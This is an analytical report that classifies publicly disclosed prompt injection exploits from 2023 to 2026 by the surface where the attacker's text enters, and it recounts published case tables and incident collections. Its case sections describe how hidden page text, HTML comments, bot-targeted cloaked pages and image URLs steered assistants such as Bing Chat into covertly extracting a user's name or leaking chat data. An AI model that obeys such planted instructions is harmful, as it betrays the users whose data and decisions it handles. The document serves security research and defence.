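# Which data surfaces publicly disclosed prompt injection exploits used, 2023 to 2026

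## What is an injection surface, and how is an exploit assigned to one?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. An attacker writes text that the software is meant to process as material, and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a line telling the assistant summarising it to forward the reader's emails to a stranger. If the attack works, the assistant sends the emails. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a form field. McHugh (2026) recalls in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* that his team had found the flaw some months earlier and called it "command injection".

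In early prompt injection exploits, the attacker was usually the user, trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules. Companies have since connected assistants to inboxes, calendars, shared drives, code repositories and the open web, where people other than the user can write. So it now matters where an attacker puts the text, and counting exploits by location requires defining the locations so that two readers would classify an exploit the same way.

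### Why data can steer a language model

David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine handles instructions and data separately, so a programmer can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The query contains placeholders for the user's input, and the engine never parses that input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because its input is one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and it only predicts the next token.

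David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool in which the developer writes an instruction to score a CV against the job requirements, and the tool appends each candidate's CV. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, that line sits in the same sequence as the developer's instruction, and the model may act on either. Developers can put markers around the CV or train the model to prioritize some instructions over others. David C sees these measures as imposing a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, and he doubts that there will ever be a complete fix. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can manipulate into misusing them.

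*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) formalizes the same situation. The context a model reads is C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments (retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs, memory contents). Developers intend the model to follow s and u and to treat d purely as content. The attacker chooses a string x to maximize the probability of a response that meets the attacker's objective while breaking the rules in s or defeating the intent behind u. The injection is direct if x goes into u and indirect if it goes into a segment of d.

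Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. One of their tests used Bing Chat's sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. They found that instructions written on the page, invisible to the user, could steer Bing Chat, making the user the victim of the attack. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that one poisoned page can compromise every user whose assistant retrieves it, with no further work by the attacker.

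Some exploits can be classed as either direct or indirect. Greshake and colleagues describe a web page that secretly adds text to whatever a visitor copies from it, which the visitor then pastes into ChatGPT. Damianakis and Psounis classify injections by position, which makes this one direct because the text is in u. Brodt and colleagues classify them by the attacker's relation to the victim, which makes it indirect because the person who pasted the text did not write it. Their test is better for sorting exploits by surface because it identifies the web page as the source.

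### What the surface is, and what it is not

An injection surface is the kind of content in which the attacker first places the injected text. People often confuse it with the route stolen data takes out, the place where the text is stored, or the format that carries it.

An exploit is assigned to the surface through which its instructions entered, regardless of how stolen data left. EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot, delivered its instructions by email. Copilot's answer then caused the browser to load an image whose web address contained the stolen data, with a Microsoft Teams service relaying the request. McHugh therefore records email under delivery and the image under a separate heading, the return channel. Entry and exit are easier to confuse in IdentityMesh, an exploit against the Comet browser, because it entered through an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub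 and then posted the victim's private email as a public comment on a GitHub issue.

Storage concerns how long an attack lasts. Many assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next, and an injection can be saved among them. Brodt and colleagues distinguish a saved note, which enters every later conversation, from a poisoned email in a mailbox, which comes back only when a query retrieves it. McHugh's labelling rules give persistence its own field: "Persistence is not a third delivery value."

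Format covers images, white text on a white background, and invisible Unicode (characters that a model reads but a screen does not display). Brodt and colleagues explicitly treat images and audio as a type of injection, not as an additional attack vector. McHugh separates the carrier, the innocent-looking document, from the concealment. In a CV with white-on-white text, the CV is the carrier and the colouring is the concealment. The code of *pikit* (2026), a toolkit for testing these attacks, separates wording from carrier. One class of component changes an injection's wording and another puts the injection into a web page, email or file, so a tester can combine any wording with any carrier. However, its examples of carriers include PDF metadata and code comments, which are hiding places inside a document and a source file.

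### The counting rule

Each exploit chain, the whole sequence from planted text to harm, counts as one unit. It is assigned to the content type where the attacker's text first appears in the sequence, regardless of when the attacker wrote each piece. In one attack on the coding agent Devin, a web page told the agent to serve its files from a local web server and then open a second page, which told it to expose that server to the internet. This is one chain, and its surface is the web page, even though the attacker may well have written the second page first.

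Direct injection is out. When the attacker types into the assistant, the surface is always the input box and there is nothing to sort.

Published descriptions often name several surfaces, so each exploit is assigned to the first one named, and a second count credits them all. For example, suppose one chain is described as "Webpage/PDF/Email" (a real entry in the table of 36 cases by Brodt and colleagues) and another as "email". The first-named count gives one web page and one email. The all-credit count gives one web page, one document and two emails, or four credits for two chains. The first-named count gives more weight to whichever surface authors tend to list first, and the all-credit count gives more weight to authors who list everything that might work, including surfaces they never tried. A ranking that holds under both counts is safer than one that holds under only one.

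These are the categories, with the neighbours that are easiest to confuse with them.

| Surface | What belongs to it | What goes elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web page | Text on a page that the assistant reads while browsing or searching | Issues and files on a code-hosting site (repository content) |
| Link | Instructions inside the web address itself | An ordinary link to a poisoned page (web page) |
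| Email | Subject, body or attachment of a message | An invitation that arrives by mail (calendar invitation) |
| Calendar invitation | Title, description or other field of an event | |
| Chat message | A post or private message on a messaging service | Text the attacker types to the assistant (direct injection, excluded) |
| Web form | An entry in a public form that ends up in an organisation's records | |
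| Ticket | An item in a help desk or task tracker | An issue on a code-hosting site (repository content) |
| Shared or uploaded document | A file that someone shares or the user uploads | A file attached to an email (email) |
| Image | A picture that reaches the assistant on its own | A picture inside an email or a page (email, web page) |
| Repository content | Source files, issues, pull requests and comments | |
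| Tool description or skill | Text that tells an agent what a tool does, or an installable file of instructions for a kind of task | Data that a tool returns (wherever the attacker wrote it) |
| Memory | A note that the attacker writes straight into an assistant's store | A note that a page or email caused the assistant to save |

The memory row will stay almost empty because of how exploits are assigned. Memory attacks are fairly common in the literature, but in nearly all of them some other content carries the instruction to the assistant before the assistant saves it.

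### Three invented hard cases

Suppose an attacker emails a picture of a meeting agenda with instructions written into it, and an assistant that can read images summarises the inbox. The surface is email because the attacker got in by sending an email. The instructions existed only as pixels, so a filter reading the body of the message would have missed them, which is a good reason to record format in a separate column. The case is harder if the recipient saves the picture and uploads it to a different assistant the next day. The rule still assigns the exploit to email, but a coder working from a write-up that begins with the upload would reasonably choose "image".

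If a web page tells an assistant to save a note, and a week later the note makes the assistant leak a document, the surface is the web page when the whole chain is counted as one exploit. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies the complete input to one session, so a coder who took the later session as the unit would correctly record the surface as memory. Someone designing controls on memory needs the session view, while someone asking where attackers put their text needs the chain.

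In the last case, an attacker posts a message in a public channel of a company's chat service. An agent connected to that service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools, fetches the message while answering an unrelated question. The surface is the chat message. McHugh's schema would allow other answers, because it lists chat, email and web as channels alongside tool output and MCP, and this message arguably fits several of them. But agents receive almost everything through tools, including mail and web pages. If such cases were coded as tool output, that category would absorb most of the others, and the count would no longer show where outsiders can write.

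Published classifications of the same exploit can differ. For SpAIware, a 2024 exploit that planted lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory, Brodt and colleagues give the entry point as a browsed web page, and McHugh gives "web or document". Both count as a web page under the first-named rule, but the all-credit count also includes McHugh's entry under documents. For the Devin attack, Chang and colleagues specify web pages, while Brodt and colleagues give only "Untrusted content", which would fit every row of the table above. Other cases are doubtful because of the categories themselves. A Word file that poses as a skill could be a document or a skill. A public support form may create a ticket, which should be classified as a web form under the rule, but will be classified as a ticket if the source mentions only the ticket. By convention, GitHub issues are grouped with repository content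 instead of tickets, because the same people can usually write both the issues and the proposed changes to the code.

### The same email, trusted or untrusted

A surface such as an email, a document, a memory entry or a skill can be trusted in one system and untrusted in another. The taxonomy by Chang and colleagues describes an injection along nine dimensions, and one of these, the source label, records whether the target system's policy designates the source as trusted or untrusted.

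Chang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's inbox under a policy that lists external senders as untrusted and internal ones as trusted. The same malicious instruction is labelled untrusted if an outsider emails it and trusted if an attacker inside the organisation does. The user's request and the surface are the same in both cases, but different defences apply. Some systems restrict what untrusted content can cause, for example by not letting it trigger an outgoing message, and the insider's email is not subject to that restriction. Chang and colleagues add that a trusted label does not make content harmless or authorise every instruction in it.

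Attackers can also get their instructions treated as trusted. Instructions planted in a trusted resource inherit its trusted label, and a rule saved to memory from an untrusted page may return later as trusted guidance. Chang and colleagues labelled six real exploits, five of which came from untrusted sources. The sixth was a copy of a legitimate skill into which a researcher had inserted invisible Unicode instructions. It counted as trusted because the user had accepted and installed it.

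Damianakis and Psounis, working from AI companies' documents, come closer to ranking by type of content. Web pages, tool outputs and uploaded files get no authority, while tool descriptions get high authority unless they arrive through MCP, in which case they get none. So even a ranking by type depends partly on who supplied the tool. The ranking also describes how models should weigh their inputs, and successful injections show that models sometimes don't follow it.

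Counting is difficult because published material often leaves out the policy. Chang and colleagues examined nine collections of test attacks and had to mark the source label as unknown for two of the best known, AgentDojo and IPIArena, because neither specifies the trust status of the injected content. They also left the label out of their automated classifier. A published exploit usually specifies the email or web page used, so a count can sort exploits by surface, but the surface alone does not show whether the system under attack had any reason to distrust it.

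## Which surfaces appear most often in the published record?

Web pages are the most common starting point. Brodt and colleagues list the point of entry for 36 studies and incidents. In 32 of them, the attacker planted text for somebody else's assistant to read. Under the first-named rule above, ten of those 32 began on a web page, six in a code repository and four in an email. Web pages stay first under nearly every way of counting single surfaces, but the order below them changes with the rule. The rule also changes whether attackers appear to get in mostly through the open web or mostly through mail, files and messages. Four larger collections from 2026 can't confirm the ranking because none separates web pages from emails.

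### The 36-case table

Brodt and colleagues compiled the table to support their argument that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware. They divide an attack into seven stages, from initial access, when the text reaches the model, to the damage. In between, the attack may achieve persistence (the text survives into later sessions) or lateral movement (the text spreads to other users or programs). Each row covers one study or incident between February 2023 and January 2026 and gives the date, the target and what happened at each stage. The initial access entry is a short phrase such as "Poisoned webpage", "Calendar invite" or "Jira ticket", and the count below uses these phrases as written.

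They call the cases "prominent", but where they present the table, they don't describe how they searched for cases, what criteria a case had to meet or whether a second person coded them. Because they argue that attacks have gained stages, they had some reason to pick attacks with many stages. That could skew the mix of surfaces, because attacks persist more easily on some surfaces than on others (an email stays in the mailbox, for example). They also say that the cases affect production systems, but six rows give the target only in general terms, such as "Email assistants" or "Multi-agent sys."

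The paper's totals don't quite agree either. The abstract gives at least 21 attacks that cover four or more stages, the introduction gives at least 15, and the table of stages adds up to 22. These figures count stages rather than entry points, but the mismatch is a reason to check the individual rows.

Brodt and colleagues tally their cases by period, product type and number of stages, but not by surface. The surface counts below are based on their initial-access column.

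The count excludes four rows because the attacker typed directly into the system. ArtPrompt gets forbidden requests past a model by spelling words in ASCII art. APwT modified a database behind an AI application, and another attack took over accounts on DeepSeek's web app. In the fourth, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. Freysa's entry is "Direct message", but it doesn't belong in the chat-message category because the attacker sent the message to the agent itself.

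That leaves 32 cases. In the table, each case stands beside the first surface that its entry names.

| Surface | First-named count | All-credit count | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web page | 10 | 11 | Not What You Signed Up For, Bing Chat Exfil, ChatGPT SpAIware, ChatGPT ZombAI C2, Prompt Infection, ZombAIs Claude C2, ChatGPT Search, Devin AI RCE, Devin expose_port, Agentic ProbLLMs |
| Repository content | 6 | 7 | CamoLeak, GitHub Copilot RCE, Copilot Backdoor, IdentityMesh, Windsurf SpAIware, AgentHopper |
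| Email | 4 | 6 | Morris II Worm, M365 ASCII Smuggling, EchoLeak, Zombie Agent |
| Document | 3 | 5 | GeminiJack, Claude Cowork, Notion AI Exfil |
| Chat message | 2 | 2 | Slack AI Exfil, CurXecute |
| Link | 2 | 2 | HashJack, Reprompt |
| Calendar invitation | 1 | 2 | Invitation Is All You Need |
| Image | 1 | 1 | GPT-4V Visual Injection |
| Tool description or skill | 1 | 1 | MCP History Theft |
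| Web form | 1 | 1 | ForcedLeak |
| Ticket | 1 | 1 | AgentFlayer |
| Memory | 0 | 0 | |
| Total | 32 | 39 | |

The two counts differ because five rows name more than one surface:

- Prompt Infection: "Webpage/PDF/Email"
- GitHub Copilot RCE (remote code execution, meaning that the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine): "Code/issue/webpage"
- GeminiJack: "Doc/Cal/Email"
- CurXecute: "Slack/GitHub msg"
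- Zombie Agent: "Received email/file"

The first-named count credits each exploit to the first surface listed, though Brodt and colleagues don't suggest that the order means anything. The all-credit count treats the "file" in Zombie Agent as a document. If it was an attachment, it belongs under email, and the total for documents drops from five to four.

Four more rows needed a judgement:

- **Devin expose_port.** The entry reads only "Untrusted content". It counts as a web page, following Chang and colleagues.
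- **MCP History Theft.** The entry reads "Malicious MCP server", and such a server supplies both the descriptions of its tools and the data those tools return. An agent reads the descriptions before it calls anything, so the case goes under tool descriptions.
- **Claude Cowork.** The entry reads "Skill file (.docx)", a Word document posing as a skill. It counts as a document, though a reader who cares more about how the agent used the file would put it with the skills.
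- **ArtPrompt.** The entry, "ASCII art encoding", is a format and not a place. The case counts as direct because the attacker writes the prompt.

Memory never appears as a point of entry, as expected under the counting rule, but stored text matters in many of the cases. Brodt and colleagues mark the injected text in six rows as the kind that returns in every later session. Two of those attacks started on a web page, two in a repository, one in a chat message and one in an email. If the count recorded where injected text ends up instead of where it starts, long-term storage would have six cases, as many as repositories have in the current count.

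The ten web-page cases also involve few products. ChatGPT accounts for three of them. Bing Chat, the coding agent Devin and Claude's computer-use mode (in which the model operates a desktop) account for two each, and the tenth, Prompt Infection, involves an unnamed multi-agent system. Half of the repository cases are attacks on GitHub Copilot. Web pages therefore lead because researchers attacked four products more than once, and a couple of write-ups about one more product could change any of the smaller rows.

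### How much the ranking depends on the rule

Counting every surface named in a case, not just the first, leaves the top four in the same order, with web pages at 11, repositories at 7, email at 6 and documents at 5. But the gaps shrink, with email trailing repositories by one case instead of two, and documents gaining two cases in which they are named second.

Web pages still lead even if every doubtful row is counted against them, with eight cases to seven for repositories. In this count, Prompt Infection moves to email, CurXecute moves to repositories because its entry mentions GitHub, and Devin expose_port drops out because its entry names no surface.

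Second place, unlike first, depends on how some exploits are classified. Repositories fall to five if GitHub Copilot RCE counts as a web page, and email rises to six if Prompt Infection and GeminiJack count as email. Both readings are consistent with the table, so the order of repositories and email is unsettled.

Counting only deployed products is harder, because the target column isn't precise. Dropping the five indirect cases whose target has only a general description leaves 27: web pages 9, repositories 5, email 3, documents 3, chat messages 2, and one each for links, images, invitations, forms and tickets. The most common surfaces stay in the same order. This test is crude, since a general description such as "AI browsers", the target given for HashJack, could well refer to real products.

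The result depends more on how broad the categories are. Web pages are one broad category, while things people send or share at work are split into six (emails, documents, chat messages, invitations, forms and tickets). The ten web pages and two links together make 12 cases from the open web, and the six kinds of sent or shared content also total 12.

The two groups differ in where the malicious content sits. Brodt and colleagues mark the attack as persisting in a store that the assistant searches, such as a mailbox or a workspace, in eight of the 12 cases with sent or shared content and in none of the 12 web cases. A user or an agent usually has to visit a poisoned page, whereas a poisoned email is already among the victim's own data. A company that lets its assistant read the mailbox but not browse the web is therefore exposed to attacks through sent or shared content but hardly at all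 to web attacks.

The tie is fragile:

| Counting rule | Open web | Sent or shared content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-named surface | 12 | 12 |
| Each group credited whenever a row names it | 13 | 13 |
| Devin expose_port left out | 11 | 12 |
| Claude Cowork treated as a skill | 12 | 11 |
| Only targets with a specific name | 10 | 11 |
| Repositories added to sent or shared content | 12 | 18 |

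The merger in the last row affects the result most, because shared workspaces account for a majority of published injections (18 of 32) only if it is accepted. The argument for the merger is that a stranger can file an issue on a public repository about as easily as send an email, and the text then stays in a place where the victim works. The argument against it is that source code also reaches assistants by other routes, such as when a developer opens someone else's project.

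Web pages are the most common single surface in the table, accounting for 31 per cent of the 32 cases, or 38 per cent with links included. Both shares are under half, so the table doesn't support the claim that most injections come from the web.

### Four larger collections

A second collection that sorted exploits by the same categories would be the natural check, but the several large collections published in 2026 each sort their material differently. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues public disclosures of AI agents that failed or came under attack. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research literature, collects every distinct attack on agents that the reviewers could find in 98 sources.

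The other two collections start from databases of software vulnerabilities. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) tests a ranking of risks by the security organisation OWASP against thousands of incident records. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines GitHub security advisories about packages connected with language models.

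The table lists them beside the 36 cases. Kappa (κ) measures how much two coders agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Collection | Size | What gets in | Check on the coding | Point of entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brodt and colleagues | 36 cases, February 2023 to January 2026 | "Prominent" studies and incidents | None described with the table | A short phrase per case |
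| Kumar and colleagues | 487 records from 602 candidates, 2022 to 5 September 2026 | Events with an agent-specific mechanism, a retrievable source and a supporting quotation | A second person reviewed every label but could see the first person's choices, so no κ | Eight broad families |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 284 attacks from 98 of 186 screened sources, to July 2026 | Attacks on an agent's behaviour, with enough technical detail to trace the path | κ = 0.75 for the class of attack, no figure for point of entry | Yes, but web pages, emails and documents share one label |
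| Lambros and Wilson | 7,714 incidents, 6,639 with a label | Records from three vulnerability databases and one database of AI harms | Three language models vote, and people checked samples of 323 and 1,200 | No, 20 types of risk |
| Shifat and colleagues | 295 advisories, 100 labelled by hand, January 2025 to January 2026 | GitHub advisories that match keywords about language models | κ = 0.76 between two annotators | No, ten types of risk |

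The registry of Kumar and colleagues comes closest to what a check would need. Its "initial vector" field describes in free text how each event began. For analysis, they group these descriptions into eight families: indirect prompt injection, direct prompt injection, malicious component, conventional vulnerability, misuse, physical environment, autonomous action without an adversary, and other. Injections by email and by web page both fall into the first family, and 113 of the 487 records are in "other".

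They also have a field called "attack surface", but it records the kind of system involved, such as a coding agent, a browser agent or an enterprise assistant, not where the attack enters. Kumar and colleagues count InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 test attacks, as covering three of their twelve surfaces because it imitates three kinds of product. All 1,054 attacks enter through a tool's response.

Because the registry keeps the original wording of each initial vector, somebody could recode it by email, web page and document. With 487 records, this would be a much stronger test than a recount of 36. The recoding would have to account for what each record represents, because Kumar and colleagues merge several reports of one event into a single record, much as the chain rule does, but a record can also stand for a whole campaign or a coordinated advisory. The registry includes 92 failures with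 no attacker, which would have to be removed first. It shares at least one case with the 36, EchoLeak, which Kumar and colleagues mark as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer.

The vulnerability databases contain some of the same exploits. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists EchoLeak, Reprompt and the GitHub Copilot exploit among its examples of agent vulnerabilities with an official identifier. These entered by email, link and repository respectively. But neither of the two studies built on those databases has a category for the entry surface. Shifat and colleagues assigned OWASP risk types by hand because the advisories don't indicate whether a language model was involved.

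An advisory carries a standard code for the programming defect. In one example, an attacker's prompt shapes the arguments of a tool, and the system passes those arguments to something that executes commands. The code identifies the resulting command injection. To learn whether the prompt arrived in an email or on a web page, a reader must rely on the description, which may not mention it.

These collections also overlap, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than it seems. Shifat and colleagues' sample consists entirely of GitHub advisories. Lambros and Wilson also draw on those advisories, and Kumar and colleagues searched them for candidates.

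### Why one review puts tool descriptions first

Truong-Le and colleagues do record where each attack inserts its content, and their order looks nothing like that of the 36 cases. They publish selected pairs of insertion point and activation condition (the event that sets the attack off):

| Where the content goes in | What sets it off | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool description or schema | The agent selects or calls the tool | 33 |
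| External content | The agent processes it at once | 28 |
| Skill package or file | Code runs or builds | 22 |
| Tool output or resource | The agent processes it at once | 18 |
| Message between agents | It spreads from agent to agent | 16 |
| Input prompt or context | The agent processes it at once | 14 |
| Model weights, adapter or template | A trigger matches | 13 |
| Skill package or file | Installation, loading or update | 11 |
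| Path by which memory is written | Later retrieval or recall | 10 |

Tool descriptions lead with 33 attacks, and skill files tie with them if no attack appears in both skill-file rows. "External content", which covers web pages, emails and documents, has 28. In the 36-case table, by contrast, tool descriptions and skills account for one case out of 32, or two with Claude Cowork. Nearly all the rest used content that Truong-Le and colleagues would call external.

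Part of the gap comes from what they count as one attack. They separate two attacks if the mechanism differs, or if a difference in access, delivery, insertion or activation changes the attack process. In their example, instructions delivered through web pages, emails, documents or tool outputs may all represent the same mechanism because they exploit the same confusion between instructions and data. So ten exploits that planted text on ten web pages could count as one attack in their data, while a poisoned tool description and a tool that turns malicious after installation would probably stay separate. This method counts the kinds of attack at each insertion point, and tools offer more kinds.

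Counting papers gives yet another order. Their class for tool attacks has the most attacks, with 70 from 21 papers, while their class for prompt injection and action hijacking has the most papers, with 57 attacks from 38 papers. The paper count is probably the better measure of what researchers work on most, and the attack count is more useful for compiling a list of things to test.

The kinds of attack counted also differ. Truong-Le and colleagues include attacks that researchers ran only in a sandbox or described in theory, but exclude attacks that produce nothing worse than an undesirable answer. That exclusion would probably remove at least two of the 36 cases: the image injection against GPT-4V and the hidden text that skewed answers in ChatGPT Search. For both, the only result Brodt and colleagues record is a manipulated response.

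The counts in this review are also less reliable than a κ of 0.75 suggests. Two coders working independently found 280 and 251 attacks, for a total of 367 distinct records. Only 164 of these were found by both coders, and the κ is based on 159 of those. It shows that the coders usually chose the same class when they agreed that an attack was there. It doesn't measure whether they agreed on where one attack stops and the next begins, and the counts by insertion point depend heavily on that decision. The coders later resolved their differences against the source documents under fixed rules, which makes the final data consistent but doesn't show that another team would arrive at the same 284.

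### What the incident records add about tools and memory

Lambros and Wilson sort incidents by risk, but two of their 20 risk types, the exploitation of MCP tool interfaces and the poisoning of an agent's persistent memory, are close to surfaces. About 29 practitioners ranked the 20 risks by importance, and Lambros and Wilson compared this ranking with one derived from the incidents.

| Risk type | Rank by experts | Rank by incidents | 90% interval for the incident rank |
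| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 4 to 18 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 | 16 | 6 to 20 |

The incident databases contain almost nothing on memory or tool interfaces. This is closer to the 36-case table, where the two counts are zero and one, than to the literature review, which includes 33 tool-description attacks. Lambros and Wilson attribute the gap to timing, since both threats are new and public records lag behind. That is plausible, and if it's right, the gap should close within a few years. But researchers may also be drawn to tool attacks because they are new, while attackers have less use for them. The incident ranks can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because their intervals cover most of the scale.

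Lambros and Wilson attribute the low rank of prompt injection to companies actively defending against it, so that fewer successful exploits reach the public record. Another possible reason is the make-up of the corpus. Most of it consists of advisories and patch notes for software defects, collected by searching for AI-related keywords, and the three models classified 2,394 of the 6,639 labelled records as outside the taxonomy, such as facial recognition errors and biased hiring tools. An exploit against a hosted assistant may never produce the usual kind of advisory, because the company fixes its own servers and users have nothing to install.

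The prompt injection labels seem accurate. When people checked them, 93 per cent were right, compared with 13 per cent for weaknesses in vector databases, the worst category. But when Lambros and Wilson ran the same classification on 46 agent incidents that an OWASP group had curated separately, it reproduced only 26 per cent of the group's labels. They also report a κ of 0.20, which measures agreement between the experts' ranking and the incident ranking, not between coders. Its interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance. Both researchers help lead the OWASP project whose list they were testing, and they present the work as exploratory.

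Memory is not a leading point of entry in any of the collections that cover it. It accounts for none of the 32 cases and ten of the 284 attacks, and it ranks 16th out of 20 in the incident data. The count of ten is probably too high under the rule used here, which would assign some of those attacks to the page or message that carried the text into memory.

Tool descriptions and skills rank near the top in the research literature but near the bottom in both the 36 cases and the incident record, so anyone quoting a single figure for them should say which kind of collection it came from.

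Prompt injection accounts for about a fifth of the cases in both datasets, but the two shares are not directly comparable. Shifat and colleagues found it in 18 of 100 advisories, and Truong-Le and colleagues classified 57 of the 284 attacks in their review as prompt injection. The review puts poisoned tool descriptions in a separate class, although they are prompt injections by the definition used here. In the advisories, prompt injection is often one label among several. Ten of the 18 also involve unsafe handling of the model's output, and ten involve an agent with too much power to act.

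### Why the point of entry is so often missing

Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts on how to report attacks on AI agents, state that no security reporting standard for agents exists. Each collection therefore depends on what the original author chose to report. Researchers who publish an exploit nearly always name the surface, because they planted the text themselves. The victim of a real attack sees the damage first and has to trace it back to the surface.

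Investigators need logs to trace a breach to its origin. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want reports to document what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, and to track delegation and trust boundaries. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to keep logs throughout their lifetime, and companies to retain those logs for at least six months. Amendments have deferred these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, the Act doesn't prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. If an assistant saved an instruction from a web page in January and acted on it in September, the logs could contain a clear record of the leak without identifying the page.

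## How do injections enter through web pages and links?

An assistant may read a web page because the user has it open or asks about its address, or because a search returns it. Software converts the page into a form the model can process and places the result in the same sequence as the user's request. If an attacker's text remains after the conversion, the model may follow it. A page can contain text that the model receives but the user never sees, so what an attacker can hide depends on how the software converts the page.

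### What the model receives

Early assistants did little filtering of web content. Kai Greshake, one of the researchers who tested Bing Chat's Edge sidebar in 2023, told Vice that Bing inserted some of the current tab's content when a conversation began, and that Microsoft wasn't clear about how it chose that content. Bing Chat followed instructions that Greshake and colleagues put in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source code that browsers don't display. In another demonstration, it followed instructions set in font size 0.

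Some newer agents clean a web page before the model reads it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in agents such as Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. A tool removes HTML tags and invisible content by fixed rules and gives each remaining element a reference number, so a "Next Page" button becomes one short line with its label and number. To click the button, the model gives the number, and the agent looks it up in a map that the model never sees. This cleaning would remove an injection in an HTML comment but not one in a product review, which is ordinary visible text.

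Other agents work from screenshots, which don't show HTML comments, so the attacker has to write something that shows up on the screen.

Chang and colleagues point out that an instruction in an HTML comment may escape a person looking at the page but not a detector that reads the full HTML. Hiding the whole page is more effective. Tenable, a security company, set up a site that recognised ChatGPT's search bot by the headers it sent and served the injected page only to that bot. Other visitors got a harmless page, which Bing could index. A user who checked the source would find nothing wrong, and researchers scanning the web for planted text would have to imitate the bot to find it.

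### What the attacker has to control

Owning a site gives the attacker the most freedom, but an AI assistant still has to visit it. Greshake and colleagues suggested attracting those visits through search engine optimisation (techniques for raising a site in search results). In their own Bing Chat tests, they inserted the injected text locally and opened the pages in Edge themselves. The tests therefore show what happened once the assistant had read a page, but not how easily an attacker could get it to read one.

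Popular forums and shopping sites already have an audience, so an attacker who posts a comment or review there needs only an account. But the attacker can't control what else is on the page, and the site's owner can delete the text. An attacker who uses a link needs neither a site nor an account on one, but has to get the victim to open the link.

| What the attacker controls | When the assistant reads the text | Cases |
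| --- | --- | --- |
| A whole page or site | The user opens it, a search returns it, or an agent visits it during a task | Bing Chat (hidden comments), ChatGPT Search, Claude Computer Use, Devin, ChatGPhish |
| A comment, review or advertisement on another site | The user asks the assistant about that page | Bing Chat (image leak), Comet, the arbitrary-click attack |
| The address in a link | The user opens the link, or asks about the page it leads to | HashJack, Reprompt |

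### Bing Chat, 2023

The first demonstration was public by 1 March 2023, when *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* (Willison, 2023) discussed it. Hidden text gave Bing Chat the secret goal of finding out the user's real name and passing it to the attacker.

In one test session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and work. When the user turned out to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had the name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" website with the name scrambled in its address, so that clicking would send the name to the attacker. Greshake and colleagues had told the model to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but had not suggested any topic or technique.

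They also found that Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass a model's restrictions), but followed one that it read on a web page. The filter evidently checked only what users typed. The injected instructions usually stayed active for the rest of the conversation.

This is good evidence that the attack was possible, but poor evidence of how reliable it was. Greshake and colleagues report that their attacks "often" worked across Bing Chat's three modes, but they give example conversations instead of success rates. Microsoft was then preventing Bing Chat from reading pages on GitHub Pages, a free hosting service, but attackers could still put injections elsewhere on the web.

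Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as Embrace The Red, then showed in *Bing Chat* (2023) that an attacker didn't need to own the page, because the planted text could be a user comment or an advertisement. After two turns of conversation, the instructions made Bing Chat output an image whose address contained an encoded summary of the page and the chat, along with any passwords on the page. The browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to Rehberger's server.

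Rehberger reported the attack on 8 April 2023, and on 15 June Microsoft told him that it had implemented a fix. He inferred from his own tests that Microsoft now allowed images only from a few trusted domains. This closes an exfiltration channel but leaves the surface open, since a comment could presumably still change what Bing Chat told the user.

### ChatGPT Search, December 2024

The Guardian tested a milder kind of harm, in which the assistant gives the user bad advice. Evershed (2024) reported on 24 December, in *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show*, that the newspaper asked ChatGPT to summarise web pages containing hidden text, including an imitation product page for a camera. According to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT assessed the product positively when the hidden text included instructions to do so, despite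 negative reviews on the page. The Guardian also found that ChatGPT could return malicious code from sites it searched.

Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions* describes a further test in which hidden text swayed the answer even when it contained no instructions. Strictly speaking, hidden text without instructions isn't prompt injection. The model treated text that the user couldn't see as part of the page.

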